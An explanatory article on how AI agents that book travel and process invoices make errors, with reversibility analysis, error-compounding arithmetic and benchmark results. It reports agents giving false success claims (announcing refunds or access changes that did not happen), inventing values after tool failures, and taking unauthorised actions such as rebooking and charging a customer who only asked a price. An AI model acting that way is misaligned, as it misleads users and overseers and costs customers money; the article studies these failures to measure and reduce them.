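# Errors by AI agents that book travel and process forms

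## What booking and form-processing agents do, and where errors enter

A task-specific agent is an AI system that does one narrow kind of job by operating other systems. Some book, change or cancel flights. Others buy goods, or copy the contents of forms and invoices into a database. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text for a person to read, these agents change systems that other people rely on, for example by making a reservation, charging a card or adding an entry to a company's accounts.

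Consumer agents reached a mass market in the autumn of 2026. In October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse, the company's personal agent, within about six weeks; shopping is its most common use, with an average purchase of over $200 (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). On December 2, OpenAI opened its rival, Dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Both products are general assistants, but when they book a trip they go through the same steps as an agent built only for booking, and can go wrong at the same points.

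### The working loop

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* describes an agent as having a language model, instructions, and tools, which are functions the model can call. Some tools fetch information, such as a list of available flights. Others take actions, such as sending an email or updating a customer's record.

The software around the model runs these parts in a loop. It passes the instructions and the user's request to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call. A tool call names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as a flight search from Chicago to Portland on Friday. The software runs the call and returns the result to the model, which picks the next step. In OpenAI's developer kit, the loop ends when the model calls a tool reserved for final output or returns a message without a tool call. Neither condition tests whether a booking exists. The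 model has only its tools' results to work from, so when a result is ambiguous, its output is a guess.

Most tools reach other systems through an application programming interface (API), a connection made for software. Where a system has none, the agent can use the website as a person would. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) described an early agent that looked at screenshots and then typed, clicked and scrolled. Working this way adds errors, such as clicking the wrong button or leaving a pre-ticked travel insurance box ticked. Operator's designers wanted the user to enter passwords and card details, and to approve an order before the agent submitted it. Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager, as Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up*, although purchases through OpenAI's Wallet feature still need the user's approval.

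### A $400 flight, from request to calendar

Suppose a traveller in Chicago types, "Book me the cheapest flight to Portland next Friday, back on Sunday, nothing too early." The agent eventually buys a non-refundable round trip for $400.

The agent first turns the user's request into a search. In Duffel's *Getting Started with Flights*, a guide from a company that connects travel sellers to airlines, a search requires an origin, a destination, dates and passenger information. Portland could be the city in Oregon or the one in Maine. "Next Friday" means this week's Friday to some people and the following week's to others. "Nothing too early" doesn't give a time, so the agent has to make up a cutoff or remember the preference when it compares results. A mistake at this stage does no harm, because nothing outside the agent has changed.

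The search returns offers, each with a price and conditions. An agent that sorts by price alone tends to pick the fare with the strictest conditions, and may not mention them. Offers also expire quickly, so Duffel tells developers to fetch the latest version of an offer before asking for passenger details and payment. An agent that skips this step may quote an old price, or find that the offer is gone and switch to a similar one that the traveller never saw.

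The agent then enters the passenger's details, which it may take from a saved profile or an old email. If the profile has "Liz" and the passport has "Elizabeth", the traveller may have trouble at the airport. If an office assistant made the request for a manager, the agent may book the seat in the assistant's name. Some airlines do not want agents to make reservations. United banned them from doing so on November 11, 2026, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*.

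The agent then buys the flight, which creates a passenger name record, an entry in the airline's system that lists the passengers and their flights, as Duffel's *What happens when I book a flight* explains. The airline's system is the system of record, the database that everyone else treats as authoritative. Check-in desks and loyalty programmes are downstream systems because they take their data from it. The card company keeps a separate record of a $400 charge.

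Paying for a flight and issuing the ticket are separate steps. Trip.com's *Quick Start* guide for developers has the seller report the payment first, after which Trip.com confirms the order with the airline and issues the ticket. Glama describes *duffel_create_order*, a booking tool made for agents, as creating a real reservation that is typically non-refundable or subject to cancellation fees. It lists three codes the tool can return after a purchase, which mean that the order is complete, that the booking is confirmed but its details will follow, or that the booking is still in process. An agent that mistakes the "in process" code for a failure may try again and buy two tickets, while an agent that mistakes it for a success may tell the traveller that the flight is booked when no ticket exists.

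Finally, a confirmation email arrives, and the agent or the mail program copies the flight times into a calendar. A colleague moves a meeting to fit the calendar, and the traveller books a hotel to match. If the ticket is for the wrong Portland, the calendar, meeting and hotel booking will all agree, which will make the ticket look right even though they are all based on the same entry. Changing the reservation later does not by itself correct the others.

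### An invoice with 20 fields

Form-processing agents start from a document. For example, a supplier's invoice might arrive on paper, and the company's accounting system might need 20 pieces of data, called fields, from it, including the supplier's name, the invoice number, two dates, the tax and the total. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the image of the page into machine-readable characters, and extraction puts those characters into the fields.

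| Step | What happens | What can go wrong | Where the result goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | A clerk feeds in the page, which becomes an image | Faint print, a missing second page, two invoices in one file | Document archive |
| OCR | Software converts the image to characters | An 8 becomes a 3; a decimal point disappears | Archive's search index; extraction |
| Extraction | The agent fills the 20 fields | Correct characters land in the wrong field, such as a subtotal entered as the total | Draft entry in the accounting system |
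| Checks | Fixed rules, or the agent, compare the fields with each other and with the purchase order | No rule covers the faulty field; the agent matches the invoice to the wrong order | Approval queue |
| Posting | The agent enters the invoice in the ledger | A duplicate, or an entry under the wrong supplier or cost centre | Budget reports, tax returns, cash forecasts |
| Payment | The payment system sends the money on the due date | Wrong amount or date, or a second payment for the same invoice | The bank; the supplier's books |

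How far an error gets before it is caught depends largely on which field it affects. Suppose an invoice shows $1,720.00 plus $137.60 in tax, for a total of $1,857.60, and OCR misreads the total as $1,357.60. The parts no longer add up, so a simple rule will stop the entry. Now suppose a British supplier gives the due date as 03/04, meaning April 3, and the agent enters March 4. The date is valid and no sum depends on it, so the payment goes out a month early. This is a silent error, meaning a wrong value or action that looks valid and triggers no warning. Arithmetic checks protect the amounts on an invoice fairly well, but they can't catch errors in dates, cost centres or order numbers.

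An agent can also enter a value that appears in no document. If a lookup of the supplier's reference number fails, the agent may make up a number instead of reporting the failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10 to 25% of cases depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response signalled the failure. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) points out that if an agent reports missing data, someone later in the process can still find it, whereas a made-up value gives nobody a reason to look. The agent's own final review may not catch the error either. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), which classifies agents' failures on accounting tasks, has separate categories for misunderstanding a tool's output and for submitting work without fully verifying it.

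### Four kinds of error

The mistakes in the two jobs fall into four kinds, and the examples here are invented.

An agent misreads a preference when it mistakes what the user wants. For example, a consultant tells an agent that she needs to be in Boston for a 9 a.m. meeting on Thursday, and it books a flight that lands at 8:40 that morning. The name, date and price are all correct. Only the consultant can see that the booking is useless, and she may not look closely until Wednesday night.

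An agent misreads data when it mistakes what a document or screen contains. For example, an applicant for housing benefit writes a monthly income of $1,250.00, the agent enters $12,500, and the benefits office turns the applicant down. Someone could check that entry against the form. Mistakes about preferences are harder to audit because there is often no written record to check.

An unauthorised action goes beyond what the user allowed. For example, a customer asks what it would cost to move his flight from Tuesday to Wednesday, and the agent moves it and charges him $75. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) studied such changes in office software and found that the most frequent included replying to emails, commenting on support tickets, and creating or cancelling calendar events. When a request was unclear, many models took a plausible action when they should have asked the user. People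 outside the workspace could see 170 of the 421 unauthorised changes, so deleting those 170 afterwards would not have fully undone their effects.

A false report is a claim that the agent did something when it did not. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to cancel a hotel room, the hotel's website times out, and the agent writes that the cancellation went through. The hotel's database correctly shows the room as booked, but the traveller believes it is cancelled and is charged for a no-show. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls this "false success" and gives the example of an airline agent that announces a $686 refund that does not appear in the database. Of 393 failed runs by now-superseded models on simulated airline tasks, 45% ended with such a claim.

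These kinds of error are defined by their causes, which a log of the agent's tool calls may not reveal. *LedgerAgent* (2026) sorts failures on airline tasks by what went wrong in the calls. Wrong inputs account for 33.9% of them, and a wrong date in a booking call could come from misreading either the person or the page. Another 47.7% are missed actions, in which the agent never made a change that the task required. A missed action mostly causes delay if the agent admits it, but leads to a false report if the agent's closing message implies that the task was completed.

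### Write actions and how hard they are to undo

A write action, meaning any step that changes something outside the agent, takes effect as soon as the other system accepts it. A wrong answer in a chat does no harm until somebody acts on it, and that person has a chance to notice the error first. The record left by a write action also lacks context. For example, a reservation contains a date but no note that the agent was choosing between two possible Fridays, so an airline employee has no reason to doubt it.

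How much an error matters depends on whether anyone can undo it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly: a complete record of that state exists, the user already has the power to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A draft invoice entry can meet all three, but the $400 ticket cannot, because the airline controls the reservation and both the airline and the card company have already acted.

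Waghmare and Sufi rank actions that can be exactly reversed first, followed by those that a further step can offset at a known and limited cost, those whose recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort, and irreversible ones. A step that offsets an action without erasing it, such as a refund after a charge, is called a compensating action. The non-refundable ticket may not qualify for a refund unless the fare rules or the law allow a short period of free cancellation. Without a refund, cancelling frees the seat but leaves the $400 with the airline, and the traveller still has to buy the right ticket. *Task-State Governance* (2026) counts a completed financial settlement as irreversible. That seems too strong for an overpaid supplier, because many suppliers will return the money when asked, though recovery depends on the supplier's goodwill and on someone noticing the overpayment.

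An agent's changes become harder to undo over time, even when a backup exists. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and another writer then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased the writer's later work in all four versions of the test. A company can likewise lose a week of staff updates when it restores an old supplier record.

OpenAI advises developers to rate each tool's risk by whether it can write, how reversible its effects are, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible, but nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and Anthropic's own model made the judgments. Counting individual calls also makes booking agents look safer than they are. If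 an agent makes 19 searches and lookups and then buys one non-refundable ticket, only 5% of its calls are irreversible, even though every job it completes has an irreversible outcome.

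## What theory predicts about how small errors add up

Entering an invoice or booking a trip takes many small steps, and usually all of them have to be right. Suppose each of n steps or fields is right with probability p, and errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. The chance that the whole job is right is then p^n. An agent that reads 99% of fields correctly will get all 20 fields of an invoice right with probability 0.99^20, or about 82%. Out of 1,000 such invoices, about 182 will contain at least one error. For 99% of the invoices to be flawless, the agent could misread no more than about one field in 2,000.

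*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that small gains in accuracy therefore matter a great deal on long jobs. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its chance of completing n steps without a mistake is p^n. That chance falls to one half at n = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p), which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reached a million steps by breaking the task into the smallest possible pieces, so that the model could handle one at a time. This approach suits invoices, whose fields an agent can read separately. It helps less with a request for "nothing too early", because splitting up the request doesn't reveal what time the traveler considers too early.

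The n in the formula can also be the number of requirements a result must meet. If a trip has 10 requirements and an agent meets each 95% of the time, only about 60% of its trips will meet all 10. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agents' failures, reports that agents often satisfy most of the constraints in a planning task and still fail the task.

### When errors are not independent

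Errors on documents tend to cluster, because a poor scan damages many fields at once. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 invoices are clean and the agent reads 99.9% of their fields correctly, while the other 100 are faded and it reads only 91%. Its overall accuracy is still 99%, but about 90% of the invoices are flawless instead of 82%. About 18 of the clean invoices and 85 of the faded ones contain errors. Review also takes less work, since a clerk who rechecks only the faded invoices will see 85 of the 103 that contain errors. Whenever documents differ in difficulty, p^n calculated from the average accuracy understates the share of flawless documents.

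*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) compared the formula's predictions with agents' actual results. It tested 19 models in simulated business software, first on single subtasks and then on chains of up to 20. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of the single subtasks, so the formula predicts that it would complete about 35% of the 20-subtask chains, but it completed 72.7%. Across all 19 models, the formula predicted 41.4% success and the agents achieved 74.4%. These figures exclude two simulated systems with many chains that no model completed.

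Part of this gap comes from the scoring. A chain passed if the final result and any earlier results it depended on were right, so some of the 20 subtasks didn't count. Successful runs typically needed only 14 calls. On an invoice, however, every field counts, because they all go into the ledger.

The other likely reason is that failures clustered in a few places. A model that handled the early part of a simulated system tended to handle the rest. Of 219 failed runs, 169 left the software in the correct state but gave a wrong or incomplete final answer, and 167 of those came from two of the nine systems.

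Agents can also do better than the formula predicts by noticing and repairing their own mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model of this, with illustrative numbers. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run that already contains an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. If agents never repair anything, about 10% of runs are still going after 100 steps. If they have a 25% chance of repairing an existing error at each step, about 60% are. A booking agent has to repair any mistake in the booking before it buys a non-refundable ticket.

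Real agents often miss the chance to correct an error. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents and found that 72% contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. The sample excluded every run that a repair had saved, so these figures don't show how often agents repair mistakes in general. The study also relied on a language model for the labelling.

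Results can also fall below p^n when a step is harder in the middle of a long job than it was in a separate test, for example because the software has shortened the conversation and dropped a condition the user set at the start. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, finds departures from p^n in both directions.

### Average success and repeated success

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent would succeed again on the same task. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on the same task in all of k separate attempts, averaged over tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That measure suits writing code, where automatic tests can pick out a version that works, but not booking travel, because a traveller can't have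 an agent buy several tickets and keep only the right one.

To estimate pass^k, testers run each task several times and calculate what share of the possible sets of k runs contain only successes. With c successes in n runs, this share is C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. For example, if an agent succeeds in three of four runs, three of the six pairs of runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 50%.

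The three invented agents below all have an average success rate of 90%.

| Success rates by task | pass^8 | pass@8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 43% | Almost 100% | 0.64 |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 58% | Almost 100% | 0.68 |
| 100% on nine tasks in ten, 0% on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |

If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, pass^8 is 0.9^8, or 43%. If it always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the rest, its average success rate is still 90%, but pass^8 is the average of 1 and 0.8^8, or 58%. Concentrating the failures in fewer tasks raises pass^8 for the same reason that concentrating errors on faded invoices left more invoices without errors.

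The last column shows outcome consistency, a measure from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). For a task with success rate p, it equals (2p − 1)^2, which is 1 if the result is always the same and 0 if success and failure are equally likely. Consistent failures are easier to manage, because a company can learn which tasks to give to its staff. But an agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy across 15 models released over two years.

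The choice of measure can change which agents look good. In tests by Wan and colleagues, the models' pass@5 scores ranged from 85% to 92%, while their pass^5 scores ranged from 42% to 86%.

None of these scores measures how much harm a failure does. An agent that declines 10% of its jobs wastes some of its users' time, but one that buys the wrong $400 non-refundable ticket in 4% of its jobs loses an average of $16 per job, even though its success rate is higher.

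### When an agent should ask

Before buying a ticket, an agent can ask a question such as "Do you mean Portland, Oregon, on Friday the 11th?" This takes up some of the traveller's time but may prevent a mistake. Let q be the chance that the planned purchase is wrong, s the share of such errors that the question would catch, L the cost of an error, and c the cost of the interruption. If the agent buys without asking, the expected loss is q × L. If it asks first, the traveller bears the cost of the interruption and of any errors that the question misses, for a total of c + q × (1 − s) × L. Asking is cheaper when:

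q × s × L > c

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the agent has chosen the wrong flight, asking the traveller would catch 80% of such errors, and the traveller would pay $2 to avoid an interruption. If the $400 ticket is non-refundable, asking saves an expected 0.05 × 0.8 × $400 = $16, which is more than $2, so the agent should ask. It should ask whenever the chance of error is above about 0.6%.

Suppose the traveller can cancel free for a day, as a US rule allows for some bookings. An error then costs perhaps $10 in time and trouble if the traveller notices it that day, and $400 otherwise. If the traveller notices 95% of errors in time, the average error costs $29.50, so the question is worth only $1.18 and the agent should buy the ticket without asking. If the traveller notices only half of them, the average error costs $205 and the question is worth $8.20. With these figures, the agent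 should skip the question only if the traveller catches at least 90% of errors within the day.

Strictly speaking, L should include only the cost of errors the question would catch. Someone who would notice the wrong Portland in a question would probably also notice it in the confirmation email, so the free day may reduce the value of asking by more than this example suggests.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds a more general version of the rule into an agent. The agent assigns a probability to each set of preferences the user might have and finds the best choice given those probabilities. For each question it could ask, it considers the possible answers and estimates how much the answer would improve its choice. It asks the most valuable question if the expected gain outweighs the burden of asking, and repeats the process until no question is worth asking.

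In one experiment, the agent saw a user's flight choices from five earlier rounds and predicted which of three new flights the user would prefer. Across this and three other kinds of task, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative was to ask the user whenever the model's confidence fell below a fixed level, regardless of the stakes. In the ticket example, asking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 0.6%, but for a $10 parking space the chance would have to be above 25%.

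The weak point is that the model supplies its own probabilities. An agent that is wrongly sure what "next Friday" means will calculate a tiny value for q and skip the question when it most needs to ask. The experiments also used a preset penalty for asking, whereas a real agent would have to guess how much a particular user minds being interrupted.

An agent also has options between asking and acting. Horvitz's 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read emails and drafted calendar appointments. The program did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead, depending on how likely it was that the user wanted an appointment. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user do the rest. A booking agent could similarly show a shortlist, or hold a fare without paying for it.

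*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares asking now with acting and letting the user correct the result, the choice that a free cancellation period creates. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reviews theories in which the timing of a question also matters. An agent that asks after its search can offer the traveller actual flights and prices, but once it has bought a non-refundable ticket, the traveller's answer is of little use.

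### The cost of noticing late

An error usually takes more work to correct the longer it goes unnoticed. In the earlier example, an agent enters a benefit applicant's monthly income of $1,250 as $12,500. If a clerk notices the same morning, the correction takes a couple of minutes. Once other offices have copied the figure from the case file, someone has to find and correct every copy.

Suppose the original entry costs $5 to correct, each copy costs another $20, and two downstream systems copy the figure every day. If there is a 20% chance each day that someone notices the error, it lasts five days on average, which means 10 copies and a total cost of $205. If the daily chance is only 5%, as is more likely with a silent error, it lasts 20 days on average and the total is $805.

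The calculation is too low if the copies are themselves copied, and too high once every system that uses the figure already has it. It also leaves out what people do because of the error. The applicant may have lost her flat by the time the office corrects its record of her income.

Agents' own errors often have time to affect later steps. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and visible failure was 67% of the run.

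Database researchers studied a similar problem decades ago. A database transaction is a group of operations that takes effect completely or not at all. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, call a transaction "dependent" if it has read data that a faulty one wrote. Cancelling the dependent transactions along with the faulty one can remove every trace of the error, but they may have dependents of their own, and the cancellations can spread out of control. An airline would not cancel every later reservation on a flight because one booking was wrong. The alternative is to leave the later transactions alone and offset the faulty one.

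### What compensating actions can and cannot restore

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, worked out how to do this for a long job that consists of several transactions. Each transaction T has a compensating transaction C that reverses its effect. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will happen:

- T1, T2, ..., Tn, if everything succeeds
- T1, T2, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1, if the job stops after step j

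An agent might book a flight, then a hotel, and then find that no rental car is available. If the trip requires a car, the agent cancels the hotel and then the flight. It cancels in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones.

A compensating action reverses the agent's change without restoring the database to its earlier state. Suppose a flight has 60 reservations, the agent makes the 61st, and two other people then book. Cancelling the agent's reservation must leave 62. If the software restored the old count of 60, it would omit the two other passengers.

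The guarantee covers jobs that stop partway. An agent can book an entire trip to the wrong Portland without any step failing, so nothing triggers the compensating actions until somebody notices the mistake. The last step then needs a compensating action too, which Garcia-Molina and Salem could often omit because their job was finished once that step completed.

Some actions can't really be undone. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of firing a missile. Someone who has sent a letter can at best write again to explain, and someone who has sent a cheque can at best ask the bank to stop payment. That request works only if it arrives before the bank pays, so delay can make a fixable error permanent.

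A mistaken flight cancellation can become harder to reverse with time. Suppose an agent cancels the wrong one of a traveller's two reservations. To correct the error, it has to book the flight again, which requires a free seat. If the flight has a 20% chance of selling out each day, the chance that a seat is still available after five days is 0.8^5, or 33%. A refund of the old fare may not cover the price of another flight.

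Other customers can also lose out. Korth and colleagues describe a flight with 100 seats and 95 reservations. One customer reserves the last five seats, the airline turns away a second customer who wants three, and the first customer then cancels. Reservations return to 95, but the second customer has already been refused and may have booked elsewhere.

Garcia-Molina and Salem note that a bug can also stop a compensating action from working, leaving the system unable to finish the job or undo it. They suggest providing a second method or calling in a programmer. Another approach is to retry the steps that remain instead of undoing the earlier ones, but this assumes that every step will eventually succeed.

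The order of the steps affects how much an agent can lose. Suppose a trip needs a $400 non-refundable flight, and there is a 10% chance that no suitable hotel is available, in which case the traveller would cancel. An agent that buys the flight first has an expected loss of $40. If it reserves a refundable hotel first, it can cancel the room at no cost when the flight is unavailable, but the fare may rise while it arranges the hotel.

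## Experiments on agents that book and change reservations

The calculations above require real success rates. Researchers measure these in simulated travel companies, where booking errors harm no one. Most of the simulations copy the design of τ-bench, the test in which Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k.

### A simulated airline

In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for a fictional airline with 500 customers, 2,000 reservations and 300 flights between 20 US cities. Six of the agent's tools change the reservation database, for example by booking or cancelling a flight. Another seven look up information, do arithmetic or transfer the customer to a human.

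The agent also receives a written policy on changes, cancellations, baggage and payment. The software enforces some of the rules, such as by returning an error if the agent tries to charge a card that isn't in the customer's profile. Other rules are left to the agent to apply. For instance, the policy sets a free baggage allowance for each membership tier and cabin, but the agent has to work out how many bags the customer must pay for.

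A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction hidden from the agent. It receives the agent's messages but not its tool calls. One instruction, from a companion test that takes place in an online shop, describes a woman who wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, and is "in debt and sad today, but very brief". Yao and colleagues rewrote the instructions until each task had only one correct result, so the test doesn't cover preferences that a customer never states.

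When the conversation ends, a program runs a final-state check, which compares the database with the correct version. For some tasks, it also searches the agent's messages for required information, such as a price. The agent can reach the right result by any route. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can therefore pass after breaking a rule, for example by making the right change without first getting the customer's approval.

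In one airline task, a customer asks to change a basic economy flight. The agent has to find the reservation, see that the policy forbids changes to basic economy tickets, refuse, and suggest cancelling the ticket and booking a new one. If it moves the customer to another flight instead, the database will not match the correct final version, and the agent fails the task even if the customer is satisfied.

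Many failures involve money. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that reruns agent tests under common conditions, lists examples from its logs. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer who had asked for a flight and had a $1,000 budget. In another run, the agent paid with the wrong credit card and then couldn't reverse the charge. The software rejects cards outside the customer's profile, so the wrong card was probably another of the customer's own, and the payment went through without an error. Another agent booked a flight from the wrong airport.

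### Scores from 2024 to 2026

Yao and colleagues tested 12 models in their 2024 paper. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, completing 35.2% of the airline tasks, while GPT-3.5 Turbo completed 10.8%. In a separate comparison, removing the policy from the agent's instructions lowered GPT-4o's score from 33.2% to 10.8% but barely changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's, which suggests that GPT-3.5 Turbo had hardly been using the policy.

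Yao and colleagues classified errors only for the online shop. GPT-4o gave a tool the wrong input or gave the customer wrong information in 55% of 36 failed runs. It chose the wrong kind of action in 25% and completed only part of the request in 19%.

In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 scored 56% on a corrected version of the airline tasks. The benchmark also added phone company tasks in which customers have to do some of the work, such as switching off airplane mode. GPT-4.1 completed only 34% of these. Its score was 18 percentage points higher when it could operate the customer's phone itself, so much of the difficulty lay in guiding another person through the steps. On the original airline test, the top score on Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard is also 56%, shared by two models from early 2025.

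The latest airline scores come from a harder test, *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), which had each model interview a simulated manager, build its own customer-service agent, and submit it to the 50 airline tasks of τ³-bench, a later revision. Claude Opus 5 scored 68%, Claude Opus 4.8 55% and GPT-5.5 38%. Each model built three agents, and the score for each task is based on the worst of the three. These figures probably understate how well the same models would do with an agent that a human had already built, so they can't be compared directly with the 35.2% from 2024.

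### Consistency across repeated runs

Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 of the airline tasks five times each with 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Where a model allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in its output. Agents still passed a task in one run and failed it in the next. Over two years of new models, reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks but hardly at all on a test of general research tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can attempt a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

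The researchers also found that making a fifth of tool calls fail, or renaming the data fields, reduced most models' performance only slightly. Rephrasing the customer's request without changing its meaning reduced it more, although the effect differed widely between models. A traveller who writes "move my flight" might therefore get a different result from one who writes "change my booking".

A language model then checked the logs for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks, and giving in to customers who tried to get around the policy. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The newest models committed far fewer violations, and severe ones were rare.

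Rabanser and colleagues also asked each agent, after it had finished, how confident it was that it had succeeded. Recent models gave more accurate estimates than older ones, which is encouraging because the rule about when to ask depends on an estimate of the chance of error. However, an agent deciding whether to buy a ticket needs that estimate before the purchase.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on scheduling, travel, customer support and shopping. The travel agent could search for flights, hold one and confirm the booking. It succeeded in 87.5% of its runs on average, and it succeeded in both of two attempts 75% of the time. If the runs were independent, both would succeed about 77% of the time, so the drop is roughly what chance predicts.

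The travel result is weak evidence because the study had only five travel tasks. The 75% also doesn't fit the stated design. Five tasks at three levels of rewording give 15 pairs of runs, and 75% of 15 isn't a whole number.

The study's broader comparisons use more runs. Across all four kinds of work, Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% when Gupta reworded the requests and added irrelevant details and mid-request corrections. Gupta didn't sort the agents' own mistakes by type. Of the faults that the test introduced, limits on how often an agent could call a tool were the most damaging. The simpler of two agent designs recovered from 38 of the 47 faults it met.

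### Twenty attempts at every task

The largest of these studies, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), introduced a test called Thinkingbox. It has 507 tasks set at five invented companies, and the researchers ran each task 20 times with each of 18 models. One company is a hotel chain, with 104 tasks such as changing dates, refunding a cancelled stay or correcting a group booking. These tasks take 8.8 actions on average, and the agent has to follow a 3,684-word policy.

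The table shows six of the strongest models. The last three columns show how many of all 507 tasks each model passed in every attempt, in some attempts, and in none.

| Model | Average success, all tasks | Average success, hotel tasks | Passed 20 of 20 | Mixed results | Passed 0 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 50.0% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 68.1% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
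| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 60.3% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 58.9% | 102 | 347 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 55.9% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 61.8% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but Opus 5 is more consistent. It passed 241 tasks every time and failed 106 every time, while GPT-5.4 gave mixed results on 334 tasks, about two-thirds of the total. Opus 5's failures are therefore easier to plan around, and a successful trial with GPT-5.4 is much weaker evidence that the next one will succeed. Kimi K3 was extremely inconsistent, solving 94% of the tasks at least once but only 13% in all 20 attempts.

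Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 30.6% for GPT-5.4, although the model passed only 128 of 507 tasks (25%) in every attempt. Their figure is higher because they raise each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task passed in 19 of 20 attempts therefore counts as 0.95^20, or 0.36, instead of zero.

The ranking also changes with the type of task. Opus 5 has the best overall average but is the weakest of these six models on hotel tasks. A company that chooses a booking agent by its overall score could pick one that does poorly on the tasks the company needs.

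A lack of general ability doesn't explain the low scores. Eight of the models scored between 91% and 95% on a standard programming test in the same software, but between 19% and 67% on Thinkingbox. Training a small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, on other Thinkingbox tasks raised its hotel score from 53% to 63%. It is unclear how much of that improvement would carry over to a real hotel's systems.

In hotel tasks, 84% of failed runs contained a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent didn't recover. Li and colleagues gave each run one label and checked for tool problems first, so a run with both a failed lookup and a wrong booking date would count only as a tool problem.

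In one example from the simulated bank, an employee with read-only access to a system asked for permission to make changes. The agent tried to grant it, but the tool returned an error because the employee already had some access. The correct procedure was to remove the old permission and then add the new one. The agent did neither, and told the employee that it had updated his access.

Li and colleagues also compared the final database with the correct one in 79,853 failed runs by 12 models across all five companies. About 78% of these runs ended with a wrong value in the database, 43% with an unwanted extra change, and 25% without a required change. A run could have several of these faults.

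Most of the failures would have been hard to spot from the conversation. In 81% of them, the agent had changed something and then closed the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool response also showed no error. A company that counted completed conversations as successes would miss most of the agent's mistakes.

### Faulty tasks and answers

An agent can fail a run because the task itself is faulty. Earlier reviewers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. The agents' success rates were considerably higher on those 26 than on the full set. Their confidence also looked more accurate, because the test no longer marked them wrong when they were right. Consistency didn't reliably improve, so the faulty tasks can't explain why agents got different results on the same task.

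Some flaws make agents look better than they are. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the original airline tasks. In those tasks, the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, and refusing leaves the database unchanged. The program therefore passes both an agent that checked the ticket and explained the rule and one that ignored the customer. The do-nothing agent scores higher than GPT-4o's 35.2% from 2024. Because it does the same thing every time, its pass^k is 38% for every k.

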